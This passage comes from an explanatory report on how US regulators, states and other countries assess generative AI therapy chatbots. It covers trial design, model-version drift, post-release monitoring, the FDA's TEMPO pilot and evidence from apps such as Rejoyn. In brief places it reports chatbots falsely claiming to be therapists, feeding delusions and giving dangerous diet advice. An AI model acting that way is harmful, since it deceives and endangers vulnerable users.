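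No maker is likely to run a trial of that size before release, so the search for the rarest harms has to rely on simulated conversations beforehand and monitoring afterwards. According to Covington, the FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if strong monitoring follows. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen had already warned the committee against this approach, arguing that the agency too often approves products first and looks for problems later.

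### Who runs the trial

The committee wanted independent investigators, but a trial can be only partly independent. In Woebot Health's trial, an outside contractor recruited the participants and assigned them to groups, and the statistician did not know who was in which group, but company staff judged the replies.

Outsiders are most valuable where judgement can change the result: choosing the margin, classifying harms, deciding whether to stop early, and analysing the data. They also need a contract that lets them publish whatever they find. Registering the main outcome before the first participant joins protects against it being changed later.

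Most people in the field have ties to the industry. Areán discloses paid consulting for Slingshot, the maker of Ash. The advice can still be sound, and it is stricter than most makers would like, but buyers should look for such disclosures in any trial report. Abrams urged Congress to fund research to reduce makers' influence over it.

### Over-the-counter sale, self-diagnosis and children

The FDA then asked the committee to imagine the maker widening its market. Each change called for more evidence.

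Selling the chatbot without a prescription to people with an existing diagnosis seemed conceivable to the committee only for mild depression. Members wanted evidence as strong as for supervised use, a reliable way to verify the diagnosis, and long-term safety data. In this part of the discussion, they asked for high-quality trials by independent investigators over a "substantial duration", in the words of the FDA's 24-hour summary. They also suggested that trials may need to show that the unsupervised product performs as well as one with human involvement. This would be a non-inferiority trial comparing the chatbot with and without a clinician, and the sample sizes above apply. Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research centre, told the committee that products for major depression should not be available over the counter because of the risk of suicide.

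The committee was much more worried about a chatbot that also diagnoses depression in people who have seen no clinician. Members doubted that current AI could reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts. They asked for close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials and a way to halt use when the product's output is uncertain. Such a product needs a study of diagnostic accuracy as well as a treatment trial. The treatment trial enrols only people the chatbot has diagnosed, so it can't measure how many depressed people the chatbot missed. To find them, clinicians have to interview people who received each answer, including "you are not depressed".

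The committee saw the highest risk in a version that diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness. If each of three conditions needed its own non-inferiority trial at a margin of 0.2, the maker would have to recruit 2,358 people in total, before allowing for dropout. Jacobson argued against rigid approval by diagnosis, since many patients have more than one disorder. One large trial with mixed diagnoses would reflect that overlap better, but it could show a good average while the product failed everyone with one of the conditions. The protocol would therefore have to set a minimum number of participants and a minimum result for each condition.

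For anyone aged 21 or under, the committee wanted large, well-controlled trials run by specialists, with continuous clinical oversight and limits on use even when a doctor prescribes the product. Members were strongly uncomfortable with any unsupervised version. They also thought developers should build a separate version for each age group, so a trial in 20-year-olds would provide little evidence about a version for 12-year-olds.

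One possible benefit for young people will be hard to test. A chatbot might offer coping skills to teenagers who can't see a therapist because their parents object. If a trial requires a parent's consent, few of those teenagers will be in it.

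## Monitoring a released product and retesting it after model changes

A trial tests only the version of the product that participants used. A generative tool may change several times before its trial report is published, whereas a drug company can sell the same molecule for thirty years.

After release, the maker may edit the product's instructions, its guardrails or the documents it searches. The company that supplies the language model may replace it, or adjust it without changing its name. The users may change too, for example when a clinic offers a chatbot tested on volunteers to everyone on its waiting list. The FDA calls a decline in performance after release "performance drift", according to 24x7 Magazine's *FDA Seeks Public Comment on Real-World AI Medical Device Performance*, and it can happen when nobody has touched the software. As Lenz explains, American quality rules require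 makers to verify a released device again when its design changes, so a decline without a design change triggers no new test.

### The life of a version and the length of a trial

Woebot Health's trial of generated text lasted two weeks in October 2023. That July, OpenAI had announced that it would retire text-davinci-003, the model that wrote most of the replies. By the time the trial report came out in 2025, OpenAI had retired the model, so even Woebot Health could not have run the tested version again.

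A treatment trial takes much longer. Suppose a maker needs six months to recruit, 12 weeks to reach the main outcome and three months to analyse the data. The first result comes after about a year, and a year of follow-up delays the final report to about 21 months. Model suppliers now release new versions every few months, though they usually keep older ones available for a while. So a maker can probably keep using one version until the main outcome is measured, but can't promise that patients will still get that version two years after the trial.

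### Controlling changes

A maker first has to fix the version by recording everything that shapes a reply: the exact model, the instructions, the guardrails, the reference documents and the settings that control how random the word choice is. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate for notice of any change and for "version pinning", in which the supplier keeps serving the same model. Its author has also proposed rerunning a standard test every night to catch model changes the supplier hasn't announced.

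Such a test is good at catching common faults. Suppose a chatbot replies poorly to 2 per cent of 500 test messages, or about 10 a night, and the maker sets an alarm to go off at 20. If failures are independent, chance alone will set it off about once a year. If an update doubles the failure rate, the alarm has about a 90 per cent chance of going off within three nights. But if an update raises the rate of a dangerous failure from 1 in 10,000 replies to 1 in 1,000, the test will produce one such failure every two nights on average, which is too few to make a difference to an alarm set at 20. Dangerous failures therefore need a separate alarm that goes off after a single failure.

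The next step is to decide in advance which changes the maker may make. The FDA does this through a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews with the original application so that the maker can later make the listed changes without a new application. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), written by a psychiatrist at the agency's digital health centre, describes the plan's three parts. The maker lists the planned modifications, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together. For a depression chatbot, the list might include moving to a later model from the same supplier. The testing protocol might require the new model to follow CBT at least as closely as the old one and to detect at least as many suicidal messages. The assessment might cover the risk that the new model agrees with users more readily.

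Guerrieri raised five difficulties with such plans for generative mental health products:

- How specific can the planned changes be?
- What limits should a plan place on automatic updates?
- How will the maker monitor whether performance holds up?
- How will the label tell users about changes that happen automatically?
- Whom must the maker notify if the product does not work as intended?

The first is probably the hardest. A company that retrains its own scan-reading software knows roughly what it will change, but a chatbot maker doesn't know what its supplier's next model will be like, so it can specify only the results that the finished product must achieve. The plan's value then depends on its tests, and Lenz complains that the FDA's discussion paper never explains how makers should write the design requirements that determine the pass marks. Until someone settles this, a cautious plan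 would let no new language model reach patients automatically. Industry groups still like the plans. ATA Action, a telemedicine trade group, asked the FDA for them in its comments on the paper, along with accountability for manufacturers, according to Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*.

Before releasing a changed version, the maker reruns the original tests. The FDA calls this re-benchmarking and would use the results from before release as the baseline. If a maker instead compares each new version with the previous one, and accepts it when users end up no more than 1 PHQ-9 point worse off, three updates can leave users 3 points worse off than the original version did. That is most of the 3.5-point advantage that Therabot had over a waitlist at four weeks. The maker should therefore compare each new version with the one used in the trial.

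The rerun also has to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in unsafe conversations from 1 to 2 per cent, a maker needs about 2,300 test conversations with each version. Software can simulate that many overnight, but clinicians can read only a fraction of them.

Finally, someone has to decide whether the change calls for a new trial. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is considering a range of controls, from a note in the maker's own quality records to authorisation before the change. The agency has not specified which control applies to which change. The table below shows one way to match them, based on the part of the treatment each change affects.

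| Change | Before release | New trial? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a helpline number | Check and record it | No |
| Tightening a guardrail | Rerun the safety tests and count how many harmless messages it now blocks | No, unless it interrupts the exercises |
| Replacing the model inside a fixed programme | Rerun all tests, and have clinicians rate sessions without knowing the version | For a treatment claim, a randomised comparison of the old and new versions |
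| Adding free conversation or long-term memory | Rerun all tests and write new ones | Yes |
| Offering the product to teenagers or without a clinician | New tests for the new users | Yes |

The comparison in the third row need not take years. The maker can ask users for consent, randomly assign them to the old or the new version, and compare their symptoms. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, this requires 393 people per group before dropout. A maker with 10,000 users might recruit them in a few weeks. Its contract with the supplier needs to guarantee that the old model will keep running until the comparison ends.

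### A confidential file from the model developer

Device makers can't report model changes that their suppliers don't disclose. The FDA has therefore raised the idea of a "Foundation Model Device Master File", in which a developer such as OpenAI or Google could describe its model to the agency in confidence. A device maker could then refer to the file in its own application, with the developer's permission. In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to arrangements for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug companies that buy them, but the FDA needs to know what is in the capsule.

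According to Innolitics, the agency would like the file to describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, how it fails on health questions, its results for different groups of people, its guardrails, whether audit logs are available, and commitments to give notice of updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product.

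The commitments to give notice are probably the most valuable item for a therapy chatbot, because a description of the model goes out of date with the next release. They are also the item a developer has least reason to offer. The scheme would be voluntary, medical devices are presumably a small part of a large developer's business, and the FDA acknowledges a "limited incentive to disclose". Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the agency to rely heavily on companies to report their own updates. A clinic would not see the file, so it should ask the maker which model version is running and how the maker would find out if that changed.

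### Watching the product in use

The most direct form of monitoring is to read conversations. The FDA is considering periodic reviews in which independent clinicians look at a sample of real messages and replies. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often the product goes wrong, but it can easily miss rare faults. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is unsafe and clinicians read 200 a month, they have an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one unsafe conversation that month. Reviewers therefore also need a second sample of conversations where faults are more likely, such as very long ones, those with the heaviest users, those from the first days after an update, and those with people who stopped writing after a worrying message. They need to count the two samples separately, because the second overstates the overall rate of faults.

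The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do part of this work. A language model can check every conversation at little cost, but clinicians should review a sample of the conversations it passes, as they would with a grader in testing.

Symptom scores show whether people are getting better, which transcripts can't, but without a control group they don't show why. If a clinic starts referring more severely ill patients, for example, average scores will shift even if the product stays the same. The scores are most useful as a warning. If people who start with moderate depression improved by 5 points on average before an update and by 3 after it, someone should investigate the drop.

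Makers also collect reports of adverse events from users, families and clinicians. These reports can reveal harms outside the conversation, such as a hospital admission, but, as in trials, most harms that users don't recognise will go unreported.

Drift alarms automatically count features of a product's conversations and alert staff when those counts change. They should track both what users write (topics, languages, the share of messages mentioning self-harm) and what the product writes (length, refusals, how often it gives out a helpline number). If helpline messages double in a week, users may be in greater distress, or an update may have made the classifier more likely to trigger those messages. A person has to investigate the cause, because the alarm only detects the change.

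Monitoring and retesting protect users only if the maker has decided beforehand which results will make it act. It might suspend free conversation the day clinicians confirm that even one reply encouraged suicide. It might also return all users to the previous version if the product starts to miss twice as many messages about suicidal thoughts. That second rule works only if the supplier still offers the previous model; otherwise, the maker needs a scripted programme to fall back on. People in the middle of treatment also need a human contact if the chatbot is withdrawn, because losing it suddenly may harm them.

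MedTech Dive reported in August 2026 that the FDA's proposal would make manufacturers responsible for monitoring, with possible roles for clinicians, health institutions and payers. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the outlet that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience "that's not always happening." Even if vendors did this reliably, clinics would still need to take part, because the vendor holds the transcripts but the clinic is more likely to learn that a patient has stopped taking medication or gone to hospital.

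### The privacy cost

People may tell a chatbot for depression things they have told nobody else, and strangers read some of them during monitoring. Removing names helps only a little, since details about a divorce, an employer and a suicide attempt can still identify the writer. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* warns that companies using patient information for monitoring must follow federal privacy rules and changing state laws on its collection, use and storage. Copies made for reviewers also give hackers another target.

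Human review may also make users less safe. Users who know that staff read conversations may leave out their suicidal thoughts, and then neither the chatbot nor the reviewers can respond to them. Hiding the review from users would be worse. A maker can limit the intrusion by having software screen every conversation, giving human reviewers only a small sample, logging who opened which conversation, and deleting review copies after a fixed period. It should also tell users plainly whether anyone watches in real time, because they may otherwise assume that a person will see their request for help.

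### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already testing an arrangement that puts more weight on data collected while devices are in use. Under its TEMPO pilot, the agency lets selected makers offer devices it has not authorised to treat patients in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. The devices must be part of care under ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare payment model that began in July 2026 and pays providers according to whether patients' health improves.

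The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets out who can take part. The manufacturer must be based in the United States, and the device must be close to ready for use. The device must also work alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment, be intended to improve outcomes in one of four clinical areas, and not present "potential for serious risk" to patients. The behavioural health area covers depression and anxiety. The agency plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each area.

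A maker starts with a short statement that identifies the device, its proposed use and the requirements it wants the FDA not to enforce. These can include premarket authorisation, the rules for investigational devices, and even the federal rules on informed consent and ethics review in research. The FDA then asks promising candidates for more:

- a description of the device and its claims
- data showing that it is adequately safe, works as designed and could reasonably be expected to help
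- information about the maker's quality system
- a plan for reducing risks and for collecting and reporting real-world data
- performance goals and a statistical analysis plan
- a timeline for collecting data and applying for authorisation
- a schedule of interim reports, for example every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress.

The standard for entry to the FDA's TEMPO pilot is a reasonable expectation of benefit. The FDA states on its page *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the chosen devices are effective for their uses in the pilot. Patients must give "enhanced consent", which, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*, means they are told that the device is in an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive certain data. They should also be told that the FDA has not yet evaluated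 whether the device is effective for that use.

The FDA announced the first participant, the glucose-monitor company Dexcom, on 22 July 2026. By 21 August it had added three more, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Cadence makes a tool for managing high blood pressure. SonderMind has a smartphone app for adults aged 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety, for use with therapy or medication. Limbic, the company behind the Limbic Care trial, offers therapy by telephone. Limbic is based in London, so it presumably qualifies through an American entity.

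Limbic's service, Unpacked, delivers CBT in scheduled 20-minute phone calls with an AI voice agent. It works on a landline, so older people without a smartphone can use it. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that clinicians remain responsible for each patient, review progress and the content of sessions, receive safety alerts in real time, and can take over. Unpacked therefore has considerably more supervision than most chatbots, and any good results will reflect the combined work of the voice agent and its clinicians.

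Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that the company gave the FDA more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* counts seven published papers, one of them a randomised, double-blind evaluation of Limbic's therapy agents that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. It adds that the public record doesn't show exactly what the FDA reviewed. The trial of Limbic Care found no advantage over a workbook in reducing symptoms. Unpacked uses speech, scheduled sessions and closer supervision, so that result doesn't settle whether Unpacked works, but it gives the FDA a good reason to look for a comparison group.

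So far the published terms of the pilot don't require a comparison group. They ask for performance goals, such as a target for average improvement, which a product could meet with patients who would have recovered without it. Limbic set up its own medical group to become a Medicare provider, so the company that makes the product also treats the patients, collects the data and earns more if the scores improve. Someone independent should at least check the scores.

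MedTech Dive reports that SonderMind's app is not for people with suicidal thoughts, manic episodes, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder, and that Unpacked also excludes people with several conditions. Even two years of pilot data with no safety problems would not show that either product is safe for the people it excludes.

Some of the pilot's terms are still unclear. Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025) notes that a company could charge for a device that would otherwise count as investigational. The FDA expects participants to apply for authorisation eventually, but Hogan Lovells found no limit on how long a device may stay in the pilot, no procedure for removing one, and no statement of what happens if the data are negative. Germany's provisional listing is stricter, since it lasts at most 24 months and ends if the study fails. FDA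 Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* questions whether the agency has the legal authority to exempt some devices while requiring authorisation for similar ones outside the programme. It also doubts that requiring authorisation would make sense once Medicare is paying for a device and clinicians rely on it. By then, withdrawing an ineffective product would be harder than refusing it at the start.

### Whether monitoring can make up for thinner evidence

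In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring. Innolitics' author argues strongly that it should, because a trial before release tests one model version in one group of people and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. The author sells regulatory services to device makers and has lobbied for this trade-off since 2024. The point about unpredictable failures is still right, since no affordable trial can find a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000.

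Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after release to fill gaps in the evidence for effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. Such reluctance is reasonable for a therapy chatbot, because monitoring deals with some failures much earlier than others.

| Failure | How monitoring finds it | When |
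|---|---|---|
| An update makes replies worse across the board | Tests before release, or nightly tests | Before patients see it, or within days |
| The chatbot misses a message about suicide | A second classifier or a clinician reading live | In time, if someone can respond at once |
| The chatbot gives dangerous diet advice to a few users | Sampled transcripts or a complaint | After those users have read it, but perhaps before many others do |
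| A user comes to depend on it, or it feeds a delusion | Patterns over weeks of conversation, or interviews | Usually after harm has begun |
| Patients put off better treatment | Medical records | Months later, if anyone looks |
| The treatment does not work | A comparison group | Never, without one |

Complaints can be slow to arrive, as with Tessa, whose diet advice came to light months after the upgrade.

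If a product's maker learns of one in ten cases of a particular harm, then on average ten people have been harmed by the time it learns of the first case. If the harm affects 1 user in 1,000, about 10,000 people will have used the product by then. Releasing it to 100,000 people at once would harm about 100 of them, and the maker would learn of about ten cases. A gradual release with a cap on the number of users therefore limits the damage more than faster detection does, at least for harms that take weeks to surface.

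Monitoring can reasonably replace some pre-release testing for rare, visible faults if the release is gradual, someone reads the alerts, and the maker can switch the product off. It can't replace a trial of whether the treatment works. A maker that skips the trial also has no tested version to compare its updates with, so later monitoring can show that the product has stayed the same but not that it ever worked. The pilot could fill that gap for Unpacked if Medicare randomly assigned eligible patients to receive the service either immediately or after six months of ordinary care.

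## Comparing the requirements with current practice

In the United States, an app with fixed lessons needs clinical data before a doctor can prescribe it for depression. A chatbot that composes every reply can reach the public without a trial if its maker claims only that it helps with stress. Many people use general chatbots such as ChatGPT for support, but these don't need a trial either, because their developers don't sell them as mental health products.

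### Prescription apps with fixed content

Rejoyn is a six-week smartphone programme for adults with major depression who already take an antidepressant. It has 18 sessions, each pairing a short CBT lesson with a memory exercise in which the user recalls the expressions on a series of faces. The FDA cleared Rejoyn in March 2024 as substantially equivalent to reSET, an app for substance use disorder. The maker, Otsuka, still had to run its own trial, because the rules for this device class require clinical data on the therapy as the device delivers it.

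The FDA's (2024) clearance file includes Otsuka's summary of the Mirai trial. The trial randomly assigned 386 adults to Rejoyn or to a sham app, whose users memorised shapes instead of faces and received no CBT. Independent raters, who did not know which app each participant had used, scored depression on the MADRS, a scale from 0 to 60. Participants started at about 28.

The trial missed its primary endpoint. Otsuka's planned analysis covered the 354 participants who completed at least one session and had at least one later assessment. Their scores fell by 9.03 points with Rejoyn and 7.25 with the sham, a difference of 1.78. If the app had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large 5.7 per cent of the time, which was above the trial's limit of 4.9 per cent. When the company analysed all 386 participants and estimated the missing scores statistically, the difference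 was 2.12 points and the probability was 2.1 per cent.

Including everyone is normally the safer choice, so the second analysis deserves some weight. But a threshold fixed in advance means little if a company can rely on another analysis when the planned one falls short. The two analyses give more similar estimates of the benefit, which is small. In the planned analysis, the sham group improved by four-fifths as much as the Rejoyn group. The width of the confidence interval implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of nearly 9 points, so the effect size is about 0.2. By week 10, four weeks after treatment ended, the difference between the groups had shrunk to 1.03 points. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of authorised products, notes that there is little long-term evidence for Rejoyn, and a headline in *Rejoyn*, from Psychiatric News, described the product's efficacy as unclear.

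Hudgens, Purnajo and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account in *Supporting the Primary Outcomes of the Mirai Trial*. Most of the team work for Otsuka or Click Therapeutics, companies with a stake in the product. They report that Rejoyn users had 24 to 47 per cent higher odds of a meaningful improvement than sham users, depending on how many points count as meaningful. In the trial, 50.3 per cent of Rejoyn users and 44.9 per cent of sham users met the 8-point threshold, so about 19 people would have to use the app for one more to improve that much. However, the confidence intervals in the clearance file for both odds figures include the possibility of no difference, and the team devised the thresholds after the trial.

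According to the file, 3.2 per cent of Rejoyn users and 4.8 per cent of sham users had clinically important suicidality during treatment. Investigators attributed no adverse event to the app. Rejoyn cannot alert the prescriber if a patient gets worse, and its label must state this.

Motivista has a stronger result. Click Therapeutics developed it to treat the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as low motivation and social withdrawal, alongside care managed by a clinician. Its 16-week trial, CONVOKE, enrolled 464 patients (PharmExec, 2025). The trial's protocol, *Effectiveness, Engagement, and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic*, required them to have been on stable antipsychotic medication for at least 12 weeks. Half received Motivista and half received a control app.

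*FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that symptoms improved by 6.8 points with Motivista and 4.2 with the control, a clearly significant result with an effect size of 0.36. Kuntz also calls this a "62% relative improvement", which is the 2.6-point difference divided by the control group's 4.2 points. That sounds much larger than 0.36 but describes the same result. In the control group, 76.5 per cent kept using their app regularly, compared with 70.4 per cent in the Motivista group, so heavier use is unlikely to explain Motivista's advantage.

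These trials resemble the randomised, blinded design that the FDA (2025) outlined in slides for its advisers. The agency can still clear a product whose trial falls short on its main outcome, as it did with Rejoyn.

On the PHQ-9, Rejoyn beat a sham app by 1.6 points in the planned analysis, while Therabot, a generative tool, beat a waitlist by 3.5. The trials differed in both their patients and what their control groups received. Since people using the sham app improved by 5.1 points, a generative tool that has only beaten a waitlist may owe much of its advantage to attention and hope.

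### Generative products sold for wellness

The FDA revised its general wellness policy on 6 January 2026, with immediate effect and without inviting comments. Under the policy, low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle are excluded from device regulation if their makers don't claim to diagnose or treat a disease. *Digital Health Policy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, explains that makers may claim to inform users about sleep, activity or stress, but may not claim to screen for, monitor or manage a condition.

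The two kinds of claim can differ only slightly. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a tracker on an app company's website, notes that claims about stress management fall within the policy, while a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder takes a product out of it. Moen found no mention of AI in the policy. A maker can therefore sell the same generated conversations without review if it markets them as stress relief rather than anxiety treatment. However, *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, warns that a product's functions can also bring it under FDA oversight if they suggest clinical decision-making.

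The revised policy also covers notifications that tell users a doctor's evaluation may help. Such a notice must not name a disease, call the result abnormal, include a clinical threshold or recommend treatment, and it can't be part of continuous monitoring to manage a condition. The FDA wrote these conditions largely with wearable sensors in mind, and applying them to a chatbot would be awkward. If someone typed "I failed again, I'm useless" every night for two weeks, the chatbot could probably suggest talking to a doctor. But if it gave the user a PHQ-9 and reported a score in the moderate range, it would probably look like a medical device, which gives the maker a reason not to measure how depressed its users are.

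For the same reason, a company has little to gain from a treatment trial. If it ran one and advertised that its chatbot reduced depression, it would be making the kind of claim the policy excludes and would face more regulation.

Makers mostly publish evidence about the quality of replies instead. Slingshot's tests of Ash, for instance, are useful but don't show that anyone's mood improved. Trials of other purpose-built tools haven't provided the missing evidence. Limbic Care reduced symptoms no more than a workbook did, and ChatMind no more than ChatGPT did.

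The policy still leaves room for argument because it covers only products that are both low-risk and free of medical claims. A breathing exercise for stress is clearly low-risk, but that is harder to argue for a chatbot that will talk all night with anyone, since some users will be suicidal or psychotic however the product is labelled. Without changing its definition of a treatment claim, the FDA could decide that open-ended conversation about emotional distress is not low-risk. That would bring many wellness chatbots under review, including some that do little harm.

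Companies seem to have noticed the incentive. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative health tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" until the agency clarifies what it needs. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. She added that the FDA has loosened some limits on wellness products but has not changed how it regulates AI that counts as a device.

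The FDA's advisers wanted labels to tell users more than a wellness label has to. According to AGG's *Paranoid Android*, they recommended that labels make clear that the product is not a human therapist, explain its limits and how it uses data, and identify the underlying language model where that is informative. These recommendations were for medical devices, so makers of wellness products do not have to follow them.

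### Why Woebot closed its app

Woebot Health had more published research than most of its competitors, but it still withdrew its consumer app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. She said language models made the problem worse because they were developing faster than the agency could work out how to regulate them.

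This is one founder's explanation of a business decision, and it may leave out other pressures, such as competition from free chatbots that converse more fluently than a script. It is still believable, because a scripted treatment app would have needed an expensive trial to gain authorisation for technology that was already losing popularity. A generative version would have entered an authorisation process with no precedent to follow.

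The closure is a better argument for clear requirements, and for applying some to the products that now avoid them, than for a lower standard for treatment claims. Critics of regulation could reasonably say that the rules helped to remove a carefully designed product, whose clinicians had reviewed every line, while leaving less carefully designed ones on sale. But a lower standard would not have made the remaining products any safer.

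### General chatbots

Nearly a quarter of people who use language models have used one for mental health, according to a study that William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University cited at the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2025. That may include people who tried it once, so multiplying it by ChatGPT's user count could overstate how many rely on it. Even so, general chatbots almost certainly reach far more distressed people than any generative AI mental health product tested in a controlled trial. Agnew also told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

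MedTech Dive reports that general chatbots are currently outside the FDA's purview. Kellie Owens, the NYU ethicist, considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of AI companions and chatbots, whether or not their makers market them for health.

Public information about distress among users comes largely from developers, including OpenAI's estimates of suicidal planning among ChatGPT users. In October 2025, OpenAI also reported that a model it had updated with help from more than 170 clinicians gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer undesirable replies in sensitive conversations. This is more evidence than the wellness policy requires of a dedicated mental health app. But OpenAI decided which replies counted as undesirable and ran the tests itself, and because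 the tests measured only replies, they can't show whether users became safer.

There is little evidence of benefit. In the ChatMind trial, people who used ChatGPT did better than people who only filled in questionnaires, but on just one of two depression scales.

Evidence of harm is no more complete, since the collected cases and chat logs of delusional users don't show how common such conversations are. In a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 adults, those who used ChatGPT most each day reported more loneliness and dependence. The researchers assigned the type of conversation, but participants chose how much to talk, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. These sources aren't enough to determine whether general chatbots do more good than harm for people in distress.

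### State laws

American states have acted faster than the FDA, and mostly without asking for evidence. Illinois, for example, enacted Public Act 104-0054 in August 2025. Therapists there may use AI for administrative tasks, such as scheduling and billing, and for supporting tasks, such as preparing notes. If the software processes recordings or transcripts of sessions, the patient must consent in writing. The act bans AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own, detecting emotions or mental states, or communicating therapeutically with patients, even if they consent. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

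Szoke and colleagues point out that the act does not let a tool qualify by proving that it is safe and effective. A chatbot with several excellent trials would face the same ban as one with none. The act also does not explicitly exempt research, so it could discourage the trials that might justify changing it.

The ban also leaves some cases unclear. Research has found that patients complete more therapy homework when text messages ask about it, but only if they are praised for doing it. An AI that asked whether a patient had done the exercise and then praised them might count as engaging in therapeutic communication. Software that alerted a therapist when a patient's words suggested a possible suicide risk might count as detecting a mental state. Szoke and colleagues argue that consenting patients should eventually be able to use tools with strong evidence.

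The act defines therapeutic communication as taking place in "a clinical or professional setting". So it probably affects clinics more than people who confide in ChatGPT at home, even though a clinic would be better able to notice when something went wrong.

Other states have chosen different methods:

- Nevada's AB 406, passed a few months before the Illinois law, prohibits companies from offering AI programmed to provide what would count as mental health care if a person provided it. Like Illinois, Nevada bans a use without setting a standard of proof.
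- Utah's HB 452, also from 2025, requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts what suppliers do with users' data. It gives suppliers a legal defence if they follow a written policy that includes testing. The tests, before release and regularly afterwards, have to check that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional.
- California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots. Operators must maintain and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The law requires safeguards and records but no proof of benefit.

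Utah's approach comes closest to an evidence requirement, though it covers only safety and sets no pass mark. "No greater risk than therapy" is also a demanding standard if a court takes it literally. Symptoms worsen in several per cent of psychotherapy patients, so a proper test would need a trial with thousands of people. In practice, a supplier will probably offer simulated conversations and clinicians' ratings.

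State rules may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order seeking a national AI policy in place of differing state laws. AGG said at the time it was too soon to know whether the order would succeed. Clinicians' groups had also asked the FDA for uniform national protections, but to prevent gaps between states rather than to reduce regulation.

### The same products in Britain and Germany

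A maker that labels its app a wellness product and avoids medical claims is more likely to stay outside medical device rules in the US than in the UK, where an app can become a medical device because NHS staff recommend it to depressed patients. But becoming a device in Great Britain may bring little extra scrutiny, since the maker can probably certify a depression chatbot itself as Class I. The FDA would not accept self-certification for the same treatment.

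The difference matters less when the NHS is the buyer, because NICE's standards apply. Rejoyn would then face a new objection, because Otsuka tested it against a sham and not against current NHS care. The Mirai trial comes close to that comparison because participants stayed on their antidepressants, but it excluded anyone who had recently had psychotherapy, which the NHS might offer such patients. An English service would probably still ask for a comparison with its own care.

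Germany ends a provisional listing if the product's study fails, so a maker whose study missed its primary endpoint, as Rejoyn's did, would have to persuade the agency that the study had not failed.

NICE is more open about uncertainty than the American system, because its committees can recommend early use and name the missing evidence. An FDA clearance is a single decision, and a buyer has to read the file to learn how close the trial's result was. None of these arrangements covers patients who use a general chatbot on their own initiative.

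### What the FDA has authorised and what it plans

The FDA has not authorised any generative device for a mental health condition. Moen found none among the 1,614 authorisations on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026. The TEMPO pilot permits Limbic's voice therapy, which is now in use, to treat patients without authorisation.

Companies that want to apply still have no guidance written for them. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a document on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatment devices, but only on its "under construction" list, below two lists of priorities. The fiscal year ended on 30 September without a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months include only one new draft, on generative AI. The mental health document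 is therefore not among them.

The general draft may well matter more to chatbot makers, since it should develop the ideas in the discussion paper that the FDA (2026) issued on 18 August. It is unlikely to settle questions specific to therapy, such as whether a sham chatbot is a fair control or how long a depression trial should last. In early November the FDA was still developing policy, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The agency would also have to take comments on a draft before finalizing it, so makers planning trials now will have to rely on the advisers' recommendations and on precedents such as Mirai and CONVOKE.

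### Claims and evidence by type of product

The table covers the United States except for its last row.

| Product type | Claim | Evidence required | Evidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-content app for depression (Rejoyn) | Reduces symptoms alongside an antidepressant and a clinician's care | Clinical data on the therapy as the app delivers it | 386 adults, sham app, 6 weeks. Missed its primary endpoint; small benefit when the analysis included everyone |
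| Fixed-content app for schizophrenia (Motivista) | Reduces negative symptoms alongside a clinician's care | The same kind of clinical data | 464 adults, control app, 16 weeks. Effect size 0.36 |
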